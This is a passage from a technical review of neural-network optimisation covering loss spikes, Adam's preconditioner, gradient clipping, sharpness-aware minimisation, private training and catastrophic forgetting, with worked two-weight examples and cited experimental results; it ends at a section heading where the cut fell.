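The two-weight network shows why the weights end up somewhere flatter. Let e be the error, w1·w2 − 1. One step changes w1 to w1 − ηe·w2 and w2 to w2 − ηe·w1. Squaring the new weights and subtracting shows that each step multiplies the difference D = w1² − w2² by exactly

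1 − η²e²

The curvature on the valley floor equals √(D² + 4), so a smaller D means a flatter minimum. D shrinks most on the steps with the largest errors and hardly changes when errors are tiny, so the flattening happens at the height of the spike.

One run starts at (4, 0.26) with a learning rate of 0.15, exact gradients and correct labels. The curvature there is about 16, above the stability threshold of 13.3, so the error changes sign at every step and grows by a factor of about 1.4. The loss rises from 0.0008 to 2.5 in 13 steps, then falls below 0.01 by step 19, and the weights settle at a minimum with a curvature of 9.7.

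The mechanism fails if the learning rate is too high. From the same start with a learning rate η of 0.25, the loss grows without bound. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that wide linear networks train without diverging if the starting curvature is below about 4/η, and that the limit is roughly 12/η for networks with ReLU activation.

A gradient that grows 1.4-fold per step is about ten times larger after seven steps. A catapult would therefore produce the late warning that *K2-Horizon* measured, which a single bad batch would not. But the catapult theory assumes a learning rate that is too high for the initial weights. In a long run, the sharpness approaches the threshold gradually, and the feedback at the edge of stability usually keeps the bouncing small. Something else must explain why the bouncing sometimes grows large late in training.

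### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

One possible cause of loss spikes is a small group of unusual examples. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. At various steps they picked out the images whose loss had just changed the most. These images fell into pairs of groups, and the two groups in each pair shared a strong feature but had different labels. For example, many images with a bright blue sky show planes, but others show something else. A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second, and the next step does the reverse. In text, one pair consisted of sequences where a colon was followed by "the" and sequences where it was followed by a new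 line.

A few examples can do this unnoticed. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and one weight x. Two examples have losses ½·1000·(x − 0.1)² and ½·1000·(x + 0.1)², and the rest don't depend on x. The average loss is x² + 0.01, which has a curvature of only 2. At x = 0 the two gradients are −100 and +100, so they cancel. If x moves to 0.1, the loss on one example falls from 5 to 0 and the loss on the other rises from 5 to 20, while the average loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.02.

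The two examples often land in different minibatches. A batch of 100 with only one of them has a gradient of length 1 at x = 0, where the full gradient is zero. So the examples that make the valley steep also produce the largest gradient noise across it.

Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training makes the network more sensitive to such features because using them lowers the loss fastest early on. The valley steepens and the two groups' losses swing further apart, until they grow large enough to cause a spike in the average loss. Then either the network relies less on the feature, which flattens the valley, or the weights move to a different valley.

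The evidence is suggestive. The images were selected by how much their loss changed, which favours examples whose loss fluctuates, and were sorted into groups by eye. But the chosen groups also had much larger gradients and higher curvature than random images. The pattern appeared in other image models, in transformers trained on text, and in a small network fitted to a smooth curve at evenly spaced points. The data for that small network had no outliers in the ordinary sense, so cleaning the data would not always remove the problem. The opposing groups depend on which features the network has learned.

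### Adam's preconditioner

A spike can also occur on a loss surface with constant curvature. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on the parabola ½θ², where gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. At learning rates far below 2, Adam's loss fell steadily and then jumped by orders of magnitude.

Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and divides each step by its square root:

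v → β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

As θ approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, so v shrinks too and the effective learning rate η/√v grows. With a momentum of 0.9 and a curvature of 1, the weight becomes unstable when this rate passes 2(1 + β)/(1 − β) = 38. The weight's swings then begin to grow, but at first they are tiny compared with √v, so v keeps falling. In one run with β2 = 0.99, the instability began at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845. By then the effective rate was far above the threshold and the loss was spiking. The rise in v then lowered the rate, and the loss recovered.

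β2 controls how slowly v changes. To double √v, a single gradient must be 55 times as large as √v when β2 is 0.999, 17 times when it is 0.99, and about 8 times when it is 0.95. When Bai and colleagues lowered β2 to 0.5 and the momentum to 0.6, the loss oscillated only slightly.

Flatness does not protect against this mechanism. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies g and √v by the same factor, so Adam makes the same updates (ignoring the small ε it adds to √v). A parabola with a tenth of the curvature therefore has spikes at the same steps, each a tenth as high. Fitting the data well can even cause a spike, because v falls this far only once the gradients have become small.

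Bai and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in real networks. In a small fully connected network, the ordinary sharpness levelled off early, but the preconditioned sharpness kept rising as v fell. It passed the threshold at step 179, and the loss spiked at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient had also passed the threshold. Raising ε to 0.1 at that moment, which caps the effective learning rate, removed the spike. The loss spiked seven times in a transformer with about 10 million weights. Before each spike, v shrank in the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers at close to the fastest rate β2 allows. Retraining with β2 at 0.9 instead of 0.999 reduced the spikes. Lower values of β2 also made spikes less frequent in a language model with 187 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens.

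The proof covers only one weight, and most of the curvature measurements used full batches. Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss surface and the preconditioner to act together in large models. The K2-Horizon and Ling runs both used a β2 of 0.95 and still spiked, so a short memory is not enough by itself to prevent spikes.

### Rounding error in the output layer

The last of these mechanisms does not involve steep directions. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. They call these failures time-bomb spikes.

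The output layer of a language model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Only differences between scores matter, so in exact arithmetic the loss surface is flat in the direction that adds the same number to every score. Plain gradient descent never moves in this direction, because the gradients for all the tokens add up to zero. Adam divides each gradient by a different √v, so its updates no longer add up to zero, and the average score drifts with no gradient to pull it back.

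The drift becomes harmful because computers store numbers with limited precision. BF16, the usual 16-bit format in large training runs, stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008, but numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 in steps of 8. Scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both scores drift down by 1,025, BF16 rounds both to −1,024, and each probability becomes 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million weights, trained on about 570 tokens per weight, changing only the precision of the output layer. At the highest learning rate, all five runs failed with the layer stored in BF16, and all five failed with it stored in 32 bits but computed in BF16. None failed with the layer both stored and computed in 32 bits. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

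Three remedies worked without higher precision. One subtracts the average token vector after every step, another penalises large scores, and the third trains the output layer with SGD and momentum instead of Adam. All three kept the rounding error small and improved stability in models with 404 million weights, where the learning rate again determined which runs failed. The researchers used learning rates well above normal to provoke failures in small models, and caution that the result may not carry over to larger ones.

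Here a flat direction causes the trouble. The weights can drift along it for a long time without affecting the loss. The second-order formula gives an excess loss of zero and doesn't account for rounding.

### Gradient clipping

All of these language-model developers also clipped gradients. Private training clips each example's gradient, but these developers clipped the gradient g of the whole batch. If g is longer than the limit C, clipping multiplies it by C/|g|, which shortens it to length C and keeps its direction. The optimiser then uses the result as if it were the real gradient. In the 375B K2-Horizon model, with a limit of 1.0, clipping was active on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2.

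The two-weight network from the earlier sections shows what this achieves when the learning rate is 0.05 and one example has a target of 100 instead of 1.

| Loss on the correct data | From (1, 1) | From (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| After one bad step, no clipping | 592 | 5,409 |
| After one bad step, limit of 1 | 0.0026 | 0.020 |
| After ten bad steps in a row, limit of 1 | 0.35 | 2.1 |

Without clipping, a run from the flat minimum recovers by jumping into the mirror-image valley, where both weights are negative, while a run from the sharp minimum diverges. With clipping, both recover easily, though the damage is still about eight times smaller at the flat minimum, matching the ratio of the two curvatures. One clipped step of plain gradient descent from a minimum raises the loss by at most about ½η²C²λ. At the stability threshold, where λ is 2/η, this bound equals ηC², so the harm is limited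 even there.

Clipping can also speed up training. In 2019 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues found that the curvature along a network's training path tends to be higher where the gradient is longer. Suppose the curvature is at most L0 + L1|g|, where |g| is the gradient's length and L0 and L1 are constants. A safe learning rate is then around 1/(L0 + L1|g|), which gives a step of length |g|/(L0 + L1|g|). For short gradients this is an ordinary step with a fixed learning rate. For long ones the step length approaches 1/L1, much as it would be fixed by clipping. Without clipping, the learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest place the weights reach, so it is smaller than necessary elsewhere. The two-weight network shows the same pattern along the diagonal. The curvature is 2 at (1, 1), where the gradient is zero, 11 at (2, 2), where the gradient's length is 8.5, and 26 at (3, 3), where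 it is 34.

With Adam, clipping mainly protects the running averages. Suppose momentum is 0.9, β2 is 0.999, and one gradient is 50 times the usual size. The first step moves the weight by 2.7 learning rates, and momentum brings the total to about 27 over the following steps. The large gradient also inflates v, the running average of squared gradients, so ordinary steps are about half their normal length afterwards and still a third shorter than normal 700 steps later. If clipping had cut the gradient to twice the usual size, the weight would have moved about two learning rates in total and v would hardly have changed.

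There are limits to what clipping can do:

- It doesn't correct the direction of a gradient. Ten bad batches in a row move the weights ten times as far as one, and the damage grows with the square of the distance, as the last row of the table shows.
- It shrinks the useful part of a batch's gradient along with the bad part, so one extreme example can waste the whole step.
- It acts before Adam divides by √v. If v has fallen too low, a gradient of normal length can still produce a step that is far too long. In the small network that Bai and colleagues studied, the gradient length was about 0.01 before the spike, a hundredth of the usual limit.
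- It doesn't stop rounding errors. The runs with time-bomb spikes all used a limit of 1.

### Warm-up and flatter regions

Learning-rate warm-up gradually raises the learning rate from near zero over the first steps of a run. The 375B model's warm-up took 4,500 steps. The developers repeated the warm-up over 1,000 steps at the start of phase 2, because they had changed the data and discarded the optimiser's running averages.

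Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2021 that learning-rate warm-up and gradient clipping work for the same reason. Early in training, the weights are often in regions too steep for the intended learning rate, and both methods keep training from diverging until the weights reach flatter regions where that rate is safe.

In the two-weight network, training from (4, 0.26) at a learning rate of 0.25 diverges immediately. If training first runs at 0.15, the catapult brings the curvature down to 9.7. Raising the rate to 0.25 then starts a second, smaller catapult, which ends at a curvature of about 6, below the new threshold of 8. A slow warm-up reduces the curvature in the same way, but in many small stages.

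In this network, clipping also moves the weights to a flatter region. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25 from the first step, the weights bounce between the valley walls, but no step can be longer than 0.25, so the loss stays slightly raised instead of diverging. Each clipped step shrinks D a little, and after well over a hundred steps the curvature has fallen to about 8 and the bouncing dies down.

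These remedies help partly by producing flatness, but cause and effect are the reverse of the usual argument, in which flatness makes training robust to outsized updates. Here the run has to get through the steep region before it reaches a flat one.

### Which spikes curvature explains

The 375B model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The engineers resumed the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The run passed this point without a spike only after the engineers went back to step 196,000. Later, they resumed it more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue.

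Chance alone would not cause five spikes at the same place. A bad batch could, but if the same data came up again after the deeper rollback, it should have caused a spike then too. The weights and optimiser averages stored in the checkpoint must therefore have been part of the cause. Google's developers had found something similar with their model PaLM, where replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes.

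Chen and colleagues tested the role of single batches in fast spikes that recover, which are distinct from time-bomb spikes. In a model with 162 million weights, they skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimiser state. New spikes followed soon after. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. The failures were also sensitive to small changes in context. Replacing one word of context with a comma cut the loss on the worst prediction from 610 to 12.7. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalisation layers suppressed the spikes in all five pairs of runs. The model's vulnerability was a property of its design and current weights more than of the data.

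Curvature best explains a spike when the loss rises over several steps as the weights oscillate, a lower learning rate prevents the spike, and training then continues in a flatter region. Outliers with opposing gradients are one source of that curvature. For Adam, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned curvature, which can exceed the stability threshold even at a minimum that is flat by the ordinary measure. Curvature doesn't explain the time-bomb spikes.

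The cause of the fast spikes in the 162-million-weight model, and of most of those in the K2-Horizon runs, is still unknown. Logs of the loss and the gradient length can't show whether the preconditioner had fallen too low or the valley had become too steep. Telling these apart requires measuring both kinds of sharpness just before a spike, and the largest model on which Bai and colleagues did this kind of analysis had 187 million weights.

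## Training methods that seek flat regions

Some training methods deliberately flatten the loss around the weights. They allow a better test of the effect of flatness than logs of ordinary training runs, which can't isolate it because the learning rate, the data and the optimiser's averages change along with the curvature. If flatness protects a network from bad gradients, those gradients should do less damage to a network trained this way.

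The most direct experiment would apply the same bad update to two networks, only one of them trained for flatness, and compare how much each loss rises. The main experiments instead add noise or wrong labels throughout training and compare final accuracy. Higher accuracy supports the argument only if the method also lowered sharpness and the lower sharpness caused the improvement.

### The SAM step

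The best-known of these methods is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. Its stated aim is to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Formally, it looks for the w that minimises

max L(w + d) over all moves d of length at most ρ

where ρ is a radius that the engineer chooses. Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too much computation, so SAM uses the point straight uphill:

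1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to the trial point w + ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient at the trial point.
4. Go back to w and use that second gradient for the update.

Each SAM step requires two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. Foret and colleagues therefore let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs.

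In this example, the two-weight network starts at (4, 0.3), with a radius of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.05. The output is 1.2 instead of 1, and the slopes are 0.06 for w1 and 0.8 for w2. The uphill direction is almost entirely along w2, so the trial point is about (4.004, 0.350). The error there is twice as large, and the slopes are 0.14 for w1 and 1.60 for w2.

Both slopes are larger at the trial point, by a factor of 2.3 for w1 and 2.0 for w2. In plain gradient descent, multiplying each weight by its own slope gives the same number, here 0.24, which keeps D = w1² − w2² almost constant. With SAM's slopes, the products are 0.56 for w1 and 0.48 for w2, so w1² falls by more than w2² and D shrinks. The SAM step reduces D from 15.910 to 15.896, about nine times the change from a plain step.

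That is still a tiny change, but it happens at every step. SAM always measures the slope 0.05 uphill of the weights, where it is nonzero even when the weights are close to the valley floor. The weights therefore keep crossing the floor, moving at most about 0.03 to either side, and D shrinks slightly each time. After about 1,500 steps the curvature has fallen from 16 to 8, and the weights continue towards (1, 1). With plain gradient descent, the curvature stays near 16.

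One plain step on the wrong label of 6 from the earlier example raises the loss by 2.1 at a curvature of 8 and by 8.3 at a curvature of 16. A SAM step on that label at (4, 0.25) raises the loss by 8.9, slightly more than a plain step does, because the error on the bad example is larger at the trial point. In this network, SAM protects against the bad label only because earlier steps have moved the weights to a flatter region.

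SAM also lowers sharpness in real networks. Foret and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM. At the end of training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The largest eigenvalue was up to 11.4 times the fifth largest without SAM and 2.6 times with it, so the few very steep directions stood out less.

### What SAM provably minimises

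SAM approximates the highest-loss point within its radius by taking one step along the gradient, and it leaves out part of the gradient formula. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) worked out which minima each version of the method tends to reach when the radius is small.

| What training minimises | Which minima it prefers |
|---|---|
| Loss at the worst point within the radius (the stated aim) | Lowest largest eigenvalue |
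| Loss at the uphill point | Lowest smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average loss in random directions at that distance | Lowest trace |
| SAM on full batches | Lowest largest eigenvalue |
| SAM on one example at a time | Lowest trace |

Minimising the loss at the point reached by the uphill shortcut would flatten the least steep of the curved directions rather than the steepest. When training uses full batches, leaving out part of the gradient happens to correct this.

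The correction comes from SAM hopping back and forth across the minimum. On a parabola with curvature λ, the hops settle at a distance of ηρλ/(2 − ηλ) from the minimum, which is largest in the steepest direction. After a while almost all the remaining gradient points along the steepest eigenvector, so the uphill point and the worst point nearly coincide. Each step then moves the weights slightly along the valley floor to where the largest eigenvalue is lower. The size of this move is proportional to ηρ², so halving the radius makes the flattening four times slower.

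The full-batch result is stronger for noisy or outsized updates, because a method can lower the Hessian trace substantially without flattening the few steepest directions.

The proof assumes a small learning rate, a radius much smaller than the learning rate, and minima that form a smooth connected surface. With full batches, it also assumes a gap between the two largest eigenvalues. The flattening takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 8,000 for the settings in the two-weight example. Ordinary training uses minibatches, and Wen and colleagues say that the gradient then need not line up with the steepest direction. The theorem therefore explains why SAM finds flatter minima, but the drop from 24 to 1.0 is better evidence of how much flatter they are.

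### Weight averaging and random smoothing

Weight averaging takes less computation. Training runs as usual, and the final model uses the average of the weights from many points along the way. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2018 that this can give flatter minima.

Averaging also reduces the effect of noise when the curvature stays the same. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the long-run excess loss is 0.026 at a curvature of 1. Averaging the last 1,000 positions reduces it to about 0.0005, because the displacements to either side cancel. At a curvature of 0.1, the excess loss falls only from 0.025 to 0.0045, because the weight drifts back toward the minimum more slowly and successive positions are more alike. Improved accuracy after averaging is therefore weak evidence for flatness. Averaging cannot prevent a loss spike, because the averaged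 copy does not affect the training run.

Random smoothing changes the training itself. Like the optimiser that Chen, Dong and colleagues proposed for language models, it minimises the average loss over randomly shifted copies of the weights, which favours a low trace. In the two-weight network, with Gaussian shifts of size s per weight, the smoothed loss is exactly

½(w1·w2 − 1)² + ½s²(w1² + w2²) + ½s⁴

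The middle term pulls the weights towards the flat point on the diagonal, but it also shrinks them. With s = 0.1, the network's output settles at 0.99 instead of 1, so too much smoothing reduces accuracy.

### Random smoothing in private training

Several groups have tested these methods in differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. In *DPlis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed each example's gradient at ten randomly shifted copies of the weights, or twenty for text. They averaged these gradients, then clipped each example's average and added noise as usual. The random shifts do not depend on the data, so they add no privacy loss. SAM's uphill move does depend on the data, and *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* notes that SAM can increase the privacy loss.

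Wang and colleagues set the size of the shifts to R times the noise that one private step adds to each weight. Noise from independent steps grows with the square root of the number of steps, so R = 10 roughly covers the displacement from 100 steps of noise. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 five times at each setting, with ε = 10.

| Smoothing | Test accuracy, lowest to highest run | Standard deviation |
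|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65–61.83% | 0.43 |
| R = 10 | 62.66–63.58% | 0.36 |
| R = 30 | 64.25–64.83% | 0.20 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The runs also varied less, as expected if the noise did less damage. Wang and colleagues tuned the other settings for training without smoothing, so the comparison was fair to the baseline in that respect. But they picked R = 30 for its results, so R = 10 better indicates what a user would gain without extra tuning.

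Smoothing also lowered sharpness, which Wang and colleagues measured by searching a small box around the weights for the largest rise in loss and dividing that rise by one plus the loss. With R = 10, this measure (multiplied by 100) fell from 564 to 341 for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it also fell for the three other networks they measured. For one of those it fell from 1.04 to 0.0000, but the search probably failed there, because that network was only about 45% accurate and its loss should have risen in at least some direction.

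The best clue that flatness caused the improvement is how accuracy changed during training. Without smoothing, a fully connected network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 43.9% to 41.1% as private training went on. Its training accuracy fell too, which rules out overfitting as the main cause. With smoothing (R = 10), test accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.0% over the same period. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drifts into sharper regions, where the same noise does more harm. Progressive sharpening, the rise in sharpness during ordinary training, would produce such a drift. Their direct evidence is thin, consisting of plots of the loss and accuracy around three checkpoints of a run with clipping.

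Another possible cause is that averaging ten gradients can shorten an example's gradient before clipping, and Watson and colleagues found that clipping did more harm than noise. Wang and colleagues did not include a run that reproduced this shortening without changing the curvature.

Their most dramatic result was on next-word prediction with Reddit comments, where smoothing cut a recurrent network's perplexity from 2,981 to 579. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would make guessing the next word as hard.) This result is also the hardest to interpret, because the unsmoothed network was already failing. Its perplexity had risen from 1,157 to 2,981 during training.

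### SAM in private federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the changes they send back. To protect clients' data, the system clips each client's whole change and adds noise to it. *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DP-FedSAM, in which clients use SAM for their local training.

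They split CIFAR-10 among 500 clients, with about 100 images each, and trained ResNet-18 for 300 rounds. In each round, a tenth of the clients trained for 30 epochs. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three trials.

| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private federated averaging | 38.23% | 43.87% | 46.74% | 49.06% |
| The same with a penalty on long changes | 38.23% | 43.93% | 46.74% | 49.06% |
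| DP-FedSAM | 39.89% | 47.92% | 51.30% | 53.18% |

SAM improved accuracy by 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The evidence that flatness caused this improvement is weaker than for DPlis, because Shi and colleagues show flatness only in plots of the loss around the final weights and do not measure sharpness.

They also found that SAM made the clients' changes shorter, so clipping removed less of them. The shorter changes could explain the improvement without any role for flatness. Penalising long changes directly didn't help (second row of the table), which seems to be evidence against this explanation. But the accuracies in the first two rows are identical at three of the four privacy levels, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to do anything.

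Shi and colleagues also find theoretical evidence that SAM's benefit is related to clipping. They derive a limit on how slowly training converges, with separate terms for clipping and for added noise. SAM improves the clipping term compared with earlier methods, but the noise term has the same form.

The results on training data suggest another cause, reduced overfitting. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the private baseline reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data and 82.2% on the test data, while DP-FedSAM reached 95.1% and 84.3%. If SAM had mainly limited the damage from noise, training accuracy should have improved as well, but it fell. Overfitting is plausible here because each client trains for 30 epochs on a small dataset.

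Shi and colleagues started from the observation that private training ends in sharper regions than ordinary training. *Privacy-preserving Fine-tuning of Large Language Models through Flatness* (2024) reports the same for language models and proposes DP-Flat, a method for reaching flatter regions. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* predicted this pattern, but most of its private runs ended in flatter regions than the ordinary ones. That small experiment doesn't refute Shi and colleagues' federated result, but it shows that privacy noise doesn't always lead to sharper regions, so a method designed to reduce sharpness may be helping for some other reason.

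### SAM and wrong labels

SAM's largest reported gains come from training on data with many wrong labels. When a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, the network can lower its training loss by memorising them, which hurts its accuracy on new data. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how much a single outsized gradient would raise the loss.

To test SAM, Foret and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and tested it on correct labels. *ASAM* (2021), a paper on a rescaled variant of SAM, repeated the comparison with the same kind of network and found a much smaller advantage for SAM.

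| Wrong labels | SGD (Foret and colleagues) | SAM (Foret and colleagues) | SGD (*ASAM*) | SAM (*ASAM*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

With 60% of labels wrong, SAM beats SGD by 42 points in Foret and colleagues' experiment and by 4 in *ASAM*. *ASAM* reports the highest test accuracy during training, which SGD reaches before it memorises the wrong labels. Foret and colleagues' SGD accuracies are low and appear to have been measured after memorisation. The two experiments must also differ in other settings, because SAM itself did better in Foret and colleagues' experiment. Much of the 42-point lead may therefore come from SAM slowing memorisation, in which case stopping SGD early would recover a large part of it.

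Random smoothing also helps when training labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested it on a private method in which several models vote on the labels for public data, with noise added to the votes. Smoothing the final model's training improved its accuracy by 0.6 to 5.3 points, and the gain was usually larger when fewer labels were correct.

In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. They compared SGD with 1-SAM, a variant of SAM that computes a separate uphill move for each example. With both methods, test accuracy peaked in the middle of training and then fell. SAM's higher peak accuracy can't come from the flatness of the final minimum, because training had not yet reached it.

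They split each example's gradient into two factors, the prediction error and the Jacobian (the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights). SAM's trial point changes both factors, so they built versions of SAM that changed only one.

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM's change to the error only | 54.13% |
| SAM's change to the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
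| Full 1-SAM | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

In a linear model, the Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights, so SAM can change only the error factor of the gradient, and this does help. Suppose the model gives a correctly labelled example a 4.7% chance of belonging to the wrong class. The size of the gradient is proportional to that error. If SAM's uphill step shifts the model's score by 1, the error rises to 11.9% and the gradient grows 2.5-fold. An equally confident prediction on a wrongly labelled example has an error of 95.3%, which rises only to 98.2%. SAM thus gives correct labels relatively more weight. Baek and colleagues saw the same reweighting in deep networks, but it accounted for under 2 of the 17 points.

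Almost all of SAM's gain came from its change to the Jacobian. In a two-layer linear network, this change is approximately a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and inputs. Adding a similar penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's improvement in ResNet-18.

However, this penalty is not clearly separate from flatness. In the two-weight network with an input of 1, the last layer's input is w1 and its weight is w2. Penalising their squares means penalising w1² + w2², which equals the sharpness on the valley floor. Baek and colleagues make a strong case against an explanation based on the final minimum, but lower curvature earlier in training could still be part of the mechanism.

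Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024) looked at individual weights in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, SAM made between 35% and 45% of the gradient's entries smaller than SGD would have. These entries increasingly pointed in the same direction as the gradient from the wrongly labelled examples, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

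They then ran SAM with those entries restored to their SGD values. By the end of training, the network had memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under ordinary SAM, while accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples was about the same. Restoring the entries also changes the path of the weights, so the experiment doesn't hold curvature fixed. Still, the immediate cause of the benefit is that SAM shrinks the parts of the updates that wrong labels dominate. A network that reached a flat region and then went back to plain SGD would lose that protection.

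## Updates made for a different objective

An update lowers the loss that produced its gradient, but the people training the network may care about a different objective. A company may fine-tune a model on new material and want it to keep its old skills. An engineer may train a robot to copy an expert's movements one at a time, when the goal is for the robot to stay upright. The damage from an update then has to be measured on that other objective, and a network can be in a flat region of the training loss without being in a flat region of the other objective.

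### A limit on forgetting

A network that learns one task and then another usually gets worse at the old one, often drastically. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and research on continual learning tries to prevent it. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, applied the second-order formula to it. Let d be the total change in the weights while the network learns the new task, and let H be the Hessian of the old task's loss at the point where training on the old task ended. If that point was a minimum, the slope term is zero, and the old task's loss rises by about

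½ dᵀHd ≤ ½ λmax |d|²

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H. The inequality holds because no direction is steeper than the steepest eigenvector.

The formula now treats a whole training run as one long update. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the second-order approximation can be arbitrarily bad over long distances, but they rely on observations that the loss of very large networks is nearly convex around its minima. They note that the trace of H is a better guide than λmax if the weights move in a random direction.

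A lower λmax reduces the limit only if |d| doesn't also grow, and in the two-weight network it does. Suppose the old target output is 1 and the new one is 1.5, and gradient descent with very small steps trains the network until it fits the new target. From the flat minimum at (1, 1), the weights move 0.318, to about (1.22, 1.22). From the minimum at (4, 0.25), which is eight times as sharp, they move 0.124. The loss on the old target rises to 0.125 in both cases, because both networks now output 1.5.

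Near the valley floor, a move of length r straight across the valley changes the output by about r√λ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. Changing the output by Δ therefore takes a move of about Δ/√λ. Substituting this length for r in the limit on forgetting, ½λr², gives ½λ · Δ²/λ = ½Δ², which does not depend on the curvature.

Flatness only delays the forgetting here. After one step with a learning rate of 0.05, the loss on the old target is 0.0013 for the network that started at the flat minimum and 0.081 for the one that started at the sharp minimum. But the flat network's output has moved only a tenth of the way to the new target, while the sharp network's has moved four fifths of the way.

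Larger networks can learn a new task partly through weight changes that hardly affect the old one, and in that case flatness does reduce forgetting. Suppose the weights are x and y, the old loss is ½ax², and the new loss is ½(x + y − 1)². Gradient descent on the new loss goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) whatever a is, and the old loss rises to a/8. Lowering the curvature a from 100 to 1 therefore cuts the forgetting from 12.5 to 0.125. Unlike in the earlier two-weight network, the new task alone determines how far the weights move.

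### Curvature against distance

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the limit on images of handwritten digits. They shuffled the pixels of every image in a task the same way, and used a different shuffle for each task. They compared "stable" training, which used batches of 16, a decaying learning rate, and dropout (switching off random units during training), with "plastic" training, which used batches of 256 without decay or dropout. The table gives averages over five runs, and its fifth column is ½λmax|d|² calculated from the two columns before it.

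| Old task | New task | Largest eigenvalue | Distance moved | Limit on forgetting | Measured forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,900 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 | 19.37 |

The limit is too high to be a useful guarantee here. It is in the thousands, while a network that guesses among ten digits has a loss of only 2.3. It also ranks the two middle rows in the wrong order.

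The measurements still support a role for curvature. Stable training on the old task cut the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 3.5 and forgetting by a factor of 4 to 8. Stable training on the new task cut the distance the weights moved by a factor of 2.4, which should have reduced forgetting almost sixfold, but forgetting fell only by a factor of 1.6 to 3. The extra distance in the plastic runs was probably mostly in directions that were flat for the old task. The distance barely depended on how the old task was trained (73.1 against 74.7, and 174.4 against 178.4), so the weights did not move further from the flatter minima, unlike in the two-weight network.

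The two regimes differ in more than curvature, though. Dropout also makes a network store the same information in several places, which might reduce forgetting by itself, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that such factors could contribute.

On 20 successive groups of five classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, stable SGD finished with an average accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 40.4% for plain SGD. The best of three methods designed for continual learning reached 50.7%, and a network trained on all the groups together reached 64.8%.

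A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima, but it also moves the weights further when the task changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore start with a high rate on the first task and lower it for each later one.

### Language models tuned in sequence

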